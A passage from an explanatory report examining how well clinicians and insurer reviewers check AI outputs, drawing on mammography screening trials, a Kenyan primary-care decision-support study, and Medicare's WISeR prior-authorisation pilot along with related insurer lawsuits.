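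Sun and colleagues tested the router on radiologists' readings of real X-rays, but nobody used its decisions in care. Because different radiologists had read different images, the researchers combined several radiologists' opinions into one, so an individual radiologist might do worse. The router also improved accuracy on two larger datasets, where the results for the AI and for radiologists assisted by it were simulated.

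Routing can also be unsafe for a group of patients even when average performance is good. *OmniMed-Jev* cites evidence that confidence scores can look well calibrated overall and still be wrong for under-represented conditions, and that statistical guarantees weaken when patients differ from those in the original data. In ordinary review, a clinician has some chance of catching a confident mistake about a rare disease, but with selective routing no one sees the case.

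## Clinicians working with AI in routine care

Trials with patients seldom report a detection rate or a wrongful override rate, because it can take years to learn which outputs were wrong. They compare care with the AI against care without it, so the difference combines the effects of the software, the clinicians' response to it and any change in how the clinic divides its work.

### How an AI score decides who reads a mammogram

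The strongest favourable evidence comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could make most of the second readings unnecessary. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how reading worked in the AI group:

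1. A commercial program called Transpara gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. By design, about a tenth of mammograms should receive each score.
2. If the score is between 1 and 9, one radiologist reads the mammogram. If it is 10, two radiologists do.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marks suspicious areas. Radiologists can see the score from the start, but have instructions to switch on the marks only at the end of their reading.
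4. The program flags roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms as "extra-high risk". Radiologists have instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
5. A radiologist can clear the woman, recall her, or refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

The AI's score determines how much attention radiologists give a mammogram, but a radiologist still looks at every image and makes every decision to recall. In the trial, only 7.2% of mammograms scored 10. The AI group needed about 1,155 readings per 1,000 women, compared with about 2,075 in the control group, so the radiologists' workload was 44% lower.

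They also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms were about as common in both groups, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which had found a smaller increase that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. Screening missed these cancers, or they grew too late for it to find. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cases) and 1.76 in the control group (93 cases). The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65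 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. The difference could easily be due to chance, so they did not establish a decrease, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, with no change in specificity. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found either at screening or in the interval afterwards. Most of the rise comes from the 76 additional cancers that radiologists found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which raise the most concern about overdiagnosis,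 so the extra detection was probably worthwhile for many of these women.

### Good results without caught errors

MASAI is strong evidence that its AI-supported method of reading mammograms is at least as good as double reading, but much weaker evidence that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, because the screening programme can do well even if they miss them.

Suppose 700 of 100,000 women have a cancer that is visible on the mammogram, and ordinary double reading finds 500 of these cancers. The AI gives 600 of the 700 a score of 10. Alerted by the score and the marks, radiologists find 560 of those 600, but they miss all 100 cancers that the AI scored lower. The programme now finds 60 more cancers, although its radiologists have corrected none of the AI's misses.

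In the trial, Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's risk score to "introduce a beneficial bias", meant to make them less likely to recall women with low scores and more likely to find cancers in women with high ones. This is sensible if the scores are accurate. But a radiologist who is less suspicious of a low-scoring mammogram is also less likely to notice that the score is wrong, and that mammogram no longer gets a second reader.

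Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI had flagged as extra-high risk, despite being told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Many of their decisions to overrule the AI must have been right, or the false-positive rate would have risen. The recall figure doesn't show how many were wrong, and it has no bearing on cancers that the AI scored low.

Other screening studies divide the work between radiologists and AI differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. AI alone found about as many as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), though radiologists still met to decide which women to recall. In the Korean AI-STREAM study, where one radiologist normally reads each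 mammogram, cancer detection was 13.8% higher with AI support. The review pools these two studies with MASAI but advises against using the result, because the three were designed to answer different questions.

### The German study and the value of reading "normal" mammograms

In Germany's PRAIM study, two readers still assessed every mammogram, with AI to support them. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software, made by the German company Vara, tagged more than half of the mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the mammograms it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist called one of these clear, an alert showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

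After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalling slightly fewer women. The adjustment matters a great deal because the study did not randomise the women. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and some used it for those tagged "normal" and switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues noticed this during the study and changed their analysis to correct for it. Their result held up under several checks but is less secure than MASAI's. At least one author is affiliated with Vara.

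PRAIM provides unusually detailed figures on how radiologists responded when AI checked their readings. They saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist, reading independently, might have flagged some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts also pointed to cancers.

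The corrections in the other direction were far fewer. Radiologists in the AI group sent 8,032 mammograms that the software had tagged "normal" for further discussion, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with fewer than three for each cancer found through the safety net. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" mammograms, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and the reading workload would have fallen by more than half.

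This is some of the best available evidence on what a human check adds in practice, and the value of that check depends on how one weighs 20 cancers against nearly 1,900 unnecessary recalls. Attentive readers might have found more than 20. In the control group, radiologists found cancer in 2.3 of every 10,000 mammograms that the software classified as normal, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. The numbers are small and the radiologists had chosen which viewer to use, so the tag may not have caused the difference. But one would expect such a difference if the "normal" tag made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram with that tag and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert.

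### An AI that checks the clinician in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model tool called AI Consult to comment on the clinician's work during the visit. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care. When an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o. The officer then sees a green tick if there is no concern, a yellow bell for optional advice, or a red pop-up for a serious problem. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can leave the decision unchanged.

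*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared officers with and without AI Consult over nearly 40,000 visits. Penda randomly assigned the officers within each clinic. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Notes from officers with AI Consult contained 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

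The published figures imply that treatment errors, as judged by the raters, fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, so they were still common. The raters agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29, much like the annotators in the hospital-admission study. Because they saw only the notes, they could not tell better care from better record-keeping. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis.

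Officers at first mostly ignored the tool. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, running the tool silently in the comparison group to record the alerts it would have raised. At the start the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing officers the alerts made almost no difference. Penda then sped up the software, appointed colleagues as "peer champions", coached officers individually and told them how they ranked against others. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Treatment errors fell by a statistically insignificant 4% in the first month, before the coaching, compared with 13% afterwards.

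The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward changing it.

Coaching officers to clear red alerts is risky because it rewards them for agreeing with the AI whether or not it is right. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, so in the other 54% the officer may have had good reason not to clear it. Physicians also found errors in 21% of the diagnoses and 34% of the treatment plans that the tool had marked green, and an officer who relies on the green tick has no prompt to look for them.

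### The randomised trial at the same clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI Consult made patients healthier. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio of 0.77 favoured the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

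Notes from officers with the tool were again better, and were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan (odds ratios of about 1.7 for each). This is the Kenyan trial that Ranji cites as a warning against assuming that better decisions mean better health. One reason for the gap between decisions and health is that most primary care patients recover within two weeks anyway, so even a real improvement in care would be hard to detect. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on rare events such as hospital admission and death.

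The trial's most useful evidence on human review is an audit of 1,000 red alerts. Experts rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified.

At most 42 of the 716 unjustified responses can have involved accepting bad advice, because only 42 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate. Officers also rejected outright at least 190 alerts that were neither. Judged by these ratings alone, they would probably have made fewer errors by following every alert. That comparison overstates the case for doing so, because one dangerous recommendation can do more harm than several missed improvements, and an officer may know things that are not in the notes, such as that the patient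 cannot pay for a test. But the figures are evidence against the idea that clinicians' main failing is too much trust in AI.

An earlier study of Penda's clinics also found the opposite problem. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when officers had to request the AI's feedback themselves. Officers changed nothing in the record in 62% of cases. The reviewers judged 115 recommendations actively harmful, and 67 of these reached the final documentation. The officers were reluctant to follow the AI, but apparently not skilled at telling its good recommendations from its bad ones.

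Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own quality team had found no harmful output when it audited 100 cases from the same version of the tool. If 7.8% of recommendations had been harmful by that team's standards, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would have been about one in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers must have used quite different definitions of harm or looked at different kinds of cases. A hospital that relies on a small internal audit should bear in mind that the result can depend on how harm is defined and which cases are reviewed.

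### Tools that clinicians stop using

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 205 British general practices, with about 1.5 million patients, to have an AI stethoscope or not. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms, one for each condition, then give a yes or no answer on whether the patient has a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) or valve disease. The doctor decides whether to use the device and what to do about the result. Practices with the stethoscope diagnosed new heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so there was no sign of an increase.

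Low use is the obvious explanation. The 972 people who used the device recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each, in practices with more than 700,000 patients. Even an excellent test could hardly change the total if fewer than 2% of patients had it. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, an account from Imperial College London, Medcalf quotes a lead researcher as saying that some practices used the device less over time because it added steps and did not work well with the record system.

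Patients examined with the AI stethoscope were nearly twice as likely to receive a new diagnosis of heart failure as those who were not, and three times as likely to have an irregular rhythm detected. The Imperial researchers take this as a sign that the device works when doctors use it, and they may well be right. But doctors listen to the hearts of patients who are breathless or have palpitations, and these patients are more likely to have heart disease whichever stethoscope the doctor uses. The randomised comparison, which avoids this problem, showed no benefit.

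Doctors' use of an AI tool can fall much faster in an emergency department. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot study in *Nature Medicine*, tested a tool called SHAKED for four weeks. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results. Expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% of decisions or visits over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both the unit with the tool and the unit without it.

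Doctors also used the tool less as each shift went on. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% for every hour worked. If that effect is constant, a doctor with a 60% chance of using it at the start of a shift has about a 10% chance eight hours later. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but crowding later in the shift or a different mix of patients could have contributed. Doctors kept using the tool for some purposes, particularly radiology consultations.

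When a tool is optional, the software's logs show when doctors use it less. If a hospital requires doctors to approve each output, the approvals will continue even if doctors stop reading the outputs. The emergency study did not measure this, but whatever makes tired doctors stop opening a helpful tool seems likely to make them spend less time checking a compulsory one.

Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in the Netherlands and Switzerland, and all of them named speed or time saved as a key reason to use AI. Two said that even very high accuracy would not make up for a large slowdown. Fifteen also wanted to keep human oversight. Speed and oversight conflict when a proper check takes as long as doing the work without AI. MASAI saved time by removing second readings, which it could not have done if two radiologists had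 still checked every score.

Seven of the radiologists worried about becoming too dependent on AI, especially when reading mostly normal scans or working under time pressure. One thought AI would make them more alert, because they would want to catch its mistakes.

### Loss of unaided skill

Deskilling would weaken human review gradually, because a clinician whose own judgement has deteriorated will find fewer errors however conscientiously they look.

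The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopy. It included only colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before the AI's introduction and the three months after. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before to 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

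A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never got the AI. Anything else that changed over those six months could have contributed. The patients may have differed, and the doctors were busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have grown used to the highlights and paid less attention when they were missing, which would be a problem for patients that day but might wear off quickly.

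A stronger study would randomly assign centres to get the AI now or a year later, and compare how well their doctors performed without it. Until someone does this, the Polish result is a good reason to measure unaided performance but not proof that AI caused the decline. It also provides no direct evidence about trainees, who have the most to lose. Two of the radiologists whom Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed feared that residents who always had AI would never develop their own sense of what is normal, and one compared it to learning to drive only in automatic cars.

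Agweyu and colleagues cite the Polish study to warn that sustained reliance on AI could erode skills, but Korom and colleagues found signs of learning at the same clinics. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first check raised at least one red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not. The officers who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them, although they may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts.

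The contrast might be due to how the two tools work. The colonoscopy software shows the doctor where to look, while AI Consult responds after the officer has written something and explains any problem it flags. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies also differ in many other ways, and Korom and colleagues did not test officers after taking the tool away.

### Oversight after launch

Even a clinic with careful reviewers needs someone to monitor the tool's overall performance, because patients and working practices change, and individual clinicians often don't notice when a system deteriorates. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the tool after launch.

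Yesil concludes that monitoring was "entirely absent". The finding does not quite support that, because researchers may not describe everything a hospital does, and 12 studies are a small sample. But it does suggest that few people consider continuing oversight essential to a deployment, or they would have mentioned it.

Penda's clinical leaders could see the inputs, alerts and final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day. They also reviewed reports of harm to patients and checked whether the AI had contributed. Without these records, they would not have discovered that officers were ignoring the red alerts. PRAIM's software vendor also monitored the software's predictions during the study. Both programmes were well organised and taking part in research, so ordinary hospitals may do less.

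### Whether human oversight is mostly symbolic

In a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet*, *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human-in-the-loop oversight offers "symbolic reassurance" more than real protection. They give three reasons. AI can spread existing inequities on a very large scale. A single reviewer, whom the oversight model treats as neutral, may not notice harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. Clinicians also work under constraints that leave them little chance to question an output properly, so review often becomes a quick approval.

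In the trials, clinicians frequently declined to act when the AI raised an alarm, which is inconsistent with the view that they approve whatever it suggests.

| Study | What the AI flagged | What clinicians did |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms | Recalled 39% of the women |
| PRAIM | Suspicious areas on mammograms a radiologist had called clear | Changed their assessment in 48% of cases |
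| Kenyan randomised trial | Serious problems in a patient's notes | Followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23% |

In all these cases, accepting the output meant extra work or admitting a mistake. Deferring is easier when the AI finds nothing wrong, so clinicians who resist its alarms may still accept an all-clear too readily. The evidence on all-clears is thinner and less reassuring. Radiologists in PRAIM spent less time on mammograms tagged "normal", and Penda's officers got a green tick for many plans that physicians later considered wrong.

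Good overall results don't show that human review is effective either, since a programme with an accurate enough AI will do well even if review is a formality. The German calculation suggests that AI in breast screening may be nearly that accurate for mammograms tagged "normal". None of these trials randomised patients between AI with human review and AI alone.

The viewpoint's argument about working conditions has more support. MASAI's 16 radiologists were specialists, most of whom read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and they could take difficult cases to a colleague. At Penda, the red alerts had little effect until managers fixed the software and coached the staff. The later Kenyan trial added no incentives to use the tool, and officers rejected or only partly followed most of its good advice. Review seems to work when an institution provides the necessary time, training and follow-up.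 Abulibdeh and colleagues make much the same point when they object to leaving responsibility with individual clinicians.

They also argue that oversight that requires a human to be constantly available is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads. Penda's experience partly supports this. Its AI tool checks the clinician's work, so care continues as usual if the officer has no time to read a yellow alert, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool. But Penda is a private urban network with good digital records and an established quality programme, and a crowded public clinic might not be able to use even this kind of tool.

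Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one input to a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. No trial described here tested any of these proposals. Their concern about inequity is also largely untested. MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, because Swedish clinics do not routinely collect them, so its favourable average results cannot show whether radiologists caught the AI's errors equally well for women of all racial and ethnic groups.

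## Human review of AI recommendations on insurance coverage

Under prior authorisation, a doctor asks the patient's insurer to agree to cover a treatment before providing it. Insurers increasingly use software to read these requests, and clinicians working for the insurers review some of its conclusions. Human review is in some ways easier to measure here than in a hospital. An insurer logs every request, decision and reversal, often within days, and can compare each decision with written coverage rules, whereas a screening programme may wait years to learn which mammograms its readers got wrong. The reviewer's task is also narrower, since it mostly involves judging whether the paperwork satisfies the rule.

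### How WISeR divides the work

In Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people, private Medicare Advantage plans routinely use prior authorisation, but traditional Medicare rarely did until 1 January 2026. On that date the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state one technology company reviews requests for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS chose procedures it considers prone to fraud or waste, and tried to leave out those where a delay would endanger the patient.

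CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) and CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) set out the process:

1. The doctor sends a request with supporting records. A doctor who skips this step can treat the patient anyway, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.
2. The company compares the request with Medicare's coverage rules, using software and clinicians. It should normally answer within three days.
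3. If the request meets the rules, the company approves it. No clinician has to look at an approval.
4. If the request seems to fail, a clinician with relevant expertise must review it before the company can refuse it.
5. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician at the company. They can also provide the treatment, have the claim denied and appeal.

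Companies can restrict their software further. According to HIT Consultant, Humata Health's AI in Oklahoma can only approve coverage requests, and it passes any it doesn't approve to a clinician.

The companies earn money only from refusals that stand. For each one, CMS pays:

payment = average regional cost of the procedure × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare's contractors already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's scores on measures such as accuracy and speed. If a procedure costs Medicare $4,000 on average and the discount is 3%, a refusal earns the company $970, or $873 if its quality score is in the lowest band. An approval earns it nothing. A company in the lowest band could make up the lost income with about 11% more refusals.

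CMS limits this incentive. It pays the company nothing for a refusal if the company approves a resubmission within 120 days, and it takes the money back if an appeal succeeds. It can also demand corrections, withhold payment or expel a company. But the first two protections work only when a doctor or patient contests the refusal, and the clinicians who check refusals work on behalf of the company that profits from those refusals.

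### What the Texas figures measure

The most interesting figures on human review in WISeR come from Texas, where the company Cohere Health handles the requests. The *Washington Post* reported them in March 2026, when CMS had not yet released any records about the pilot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cited them in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), its lawsuit against CMS for those records.

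Cohere initially approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%. On the simplest reading, the software approved 620 of every 1,000 requests, and clinicians approved 220 of the remaining 380 (58%), so they were clearly not just deferring to the software.

But the 62% is ambiguous. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes it as the approval rate "on the first submission". WISeR's rules require a clinician to review any request before it is refused. If the first-submission results include those clinician refusals, some of the 220 later approvals reversed a human decision as well as the software's. The 58% would then partly measure how often a second review changes the result of the first, and the first clinician's check would seem less effective.

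If the 62% does cover only the software, "reversal" may be too strong a word. Software that can only approve passes a case on when it hasn't found enough evidence to approve it, much as a hospital's AI might refer an uncertain scan to a radiologist. This is not a recommendation to refuse. EFF's complaint presents the same figures as a sign that AI systems are "denying care at disproportionately high rates", but on this reading they do not show that.

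A later approval also doesn't prove that the software made a mistake. If the software withholds approval because a request lacks the required record of earlier treatment, and a clinician approves it once the record arrives, both decisions are correct. According to RISE's *New report*, doctors in the pilot states reported frequent requests for more documentation, and some called elderly patients back just to strengthen the file. Cohere's chief medical officer expects approval rates to rise as doctors learn what to send.

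The 58% is therefore not a detection rate, which would require an independent auditor to decide which requests met Medicare's rules. Suppose the auditor found that 250 of the 380 requests did, and that clinicians had approved 200 of those and 20 of the other 130. Their detection rate would be 80%, and they would have wrongly overridden 15% of the software's correct decisions. Other splits of the same 220 approvals would give quite different rates.

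EFF also compares the 84% with Medicare Advantage's approval rate of more than 92%. That comparison is weak evidence of excessive refusals because CMS chose procedures for WISeR that it suspected were often unnecessary, and the Medicare Advantage figure includes partial approvals.

Sources disagree about whether AI matters much in the pilot. An engineer told Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the companies' technology plays little or no part. Under CMS's own rules, the companies make the decisions, and in May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to them. CMS could settle the question by publishing the software's recommendation alongside the clinician's decision for each request. The measures in its request for applications include refusals,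 resubmissions and reversals, but not that comparison.

### The decisions that reviewers never see

WISeR's clinicians check refusals and can correct a wrong one, but a wrong approval normally takes effect without any clinician seeing it. If the auditor in the example above also found that 50 of the 620 initial approvals broke Medicare's rules, there would be 300 wrong decisions in all. Clinicians would have corrected 200 of them, so their detection rate would fall from 80% to 67%.

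This design is defensible because a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain, while reviewing every approval would delay care for people who are entitled to it. The company also has no financial reason to approve too much. Wrong approvals still matter because they waste money and can expose patients to the risks of surgery they do not need. CMS plans to audit whether companies' decisions follow its coverage rules, so it may review some approvals afterwards, but an audit does not stop an individual procedure.

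About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, which covers Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished, according to records that EFF released in September 2026. The company said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. An approval rate from that period would not have measured the quality of its AI or its clinicians.

The opposite problem is care that doctors stop requesting. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a *JAMA* study by Neprash and Barnett of the pilot's first six months. Compared with other states, use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and use of the other targeted services by about 20%, while use of untargeted services did not change significantly. Some of that fall presumably comes from refusals and delays. Some presumably comes from doctors who decided that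 a request was not worth the trouble, and a reviewer cannot reverse those decisions. The study cannot show whether the patients needed the care they went without, as the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges.

Approval rates will also become harder to compare over time. From July 2026, CMS planned to let doctors skip prior authorisation if they had made at least ten requests and the company had approved 90% of them. Suppose these doctors make 40% of the requests in a state and have a 95% approval rate, while the state's overall rate is 84%. Once their requests are no longer counted, the overall rate falls to 77%, even though the reviewers are just as strict as before.

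### What the released records add

*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) announced the first release of about 1,000 pages on 8 September. A status report in the release showed that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, had refused more requests than it approved. According to EFF, one request had waited 83 days for an answer.

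On 27 October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced over 800 more pages. These include CMS's letters to four of the six companies, which Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes in detail:

| Company | What CMS raised, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
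| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline |

Genzeon accepted responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said its clinical reviews were unaffected. CMS later required Virtix to produce a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour deadline, according to Parker Poe (2026).

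Most of these failures concern delay and paperwork, which a clinician's judgement about a refusal cannot fix. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. In the Texas figures, a request that a clinician eventually approves counts as a success, however long the patient waited. The letter to Virtix is the most relevant to human review, because it shows that CMS doubted whether the company was following its guidance on refusals, even though a clinician was supposed to have checked each one. But the letters do not show how many refusals were wrong, or what happened to the patients.

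The pilot's future is uncertain. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot. A stopgap spending law keeps it running until 11 December 2026.

### Disputed sign-offs at UnitedHealth and Cigna

WISeR's reviewers appear to change many outcomes, but patients in two sets of lawsuits against private insurers allege that human review changed almost nothing.

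The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs, who are Medicare Advantage patients or their families, allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off care against the advice of patients' doctors, and pressured staff not to depart from the estimates. If so, staff were involved in the decisions but had little freedom to disagree with the tool. UnitedHealth replies that the tool does not make coverage decisions, which it says depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. It says nH Predict helps staff tell families and carers what support a patient may need.

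The plaintiffs also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, because patients won 90% of their appeals. This figure has the same weakness as the Texas one, but to a greater degree, since the plaintiffs themselves say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If 100,000 patients were refused care, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Those 180 reversals would be serious, but patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so nobody could infer that 90,000 of the refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth also couldn't infer from the low number of appeals that the remaining refusals were right.

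Cigna's PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") is a simpler tool. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna covers the test or procedure, and sends mismatches to a company doctor to refuse. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients sued, alleging that the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the medical records. Cigna says that PxDx is a sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests. Cigna also says that PxDx does not deny anyone care, since the review happens after treatment, but a refusal can still leave the patient with the bill.

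Nobody could read a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so a doctor's signature given that quickly is almost no evidence that a refusal was correct. The refusals could still have been correct, because a simple matching rule might be right nearly every time. If the allegation is true, the accuracy of the process depended entirely on the list of approved diagnoses.

In February 2025, a federal judge let part of the UnitedHealth case go ahead. The surviving claims depend largely on whether the company's plan documents promised that clinicians would make these decisions, so the plaintiffs could win without proving that nH Predict is inaccurate. In The Contrarian's *Pretending AI Tools Are Doctors Will Harm Millions on Medicare*, written before WISeR began, a lawyer for the plaintiffs said that courts had allowed the class actions against UnitedHealth, Cigna and a third insurer, Humana, to proceed.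 All three had reached discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Those rulings did not decide whether the allegations are true. Records of how often staff departed from nH Predict's estimates, or how long Cigna's doctors kept each file open, would be much better evidence than either side's description of the review process.

### California's rule on who may refuse care

California responded to such allegations with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. Health plans and insurers regulated by the state may still use AI to review requests, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That professional must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

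Like WISeR, the law requires human review of refusals but lets insurers automate approvals. Its provision on what the reviewer must consider may be more useful, because a rule that required only a doctor's signature would have allowed the process that Cigna's critics describe. Regulators would still need to find out whether reviewers read the records. The law also does not govern traditional Medicare or the many employer health plans that federal law exempts from state insurance rules.

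It is unclear whether SB 1120 has reduced wrongful refusals. A lower refusal rate would not be enough to show this, because insurers might be approving more requests of every kind. A better test would have independent clinicians judge a random sample of refusals from before and after January 2025, without knowing which period each came from. The sample would include refusals that nobody appealed.

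## What a transparency report on a clinical AI system contains

The developer of a clinical AI tool usually writes its transparency report, since only the developer has the training data and the early test results.

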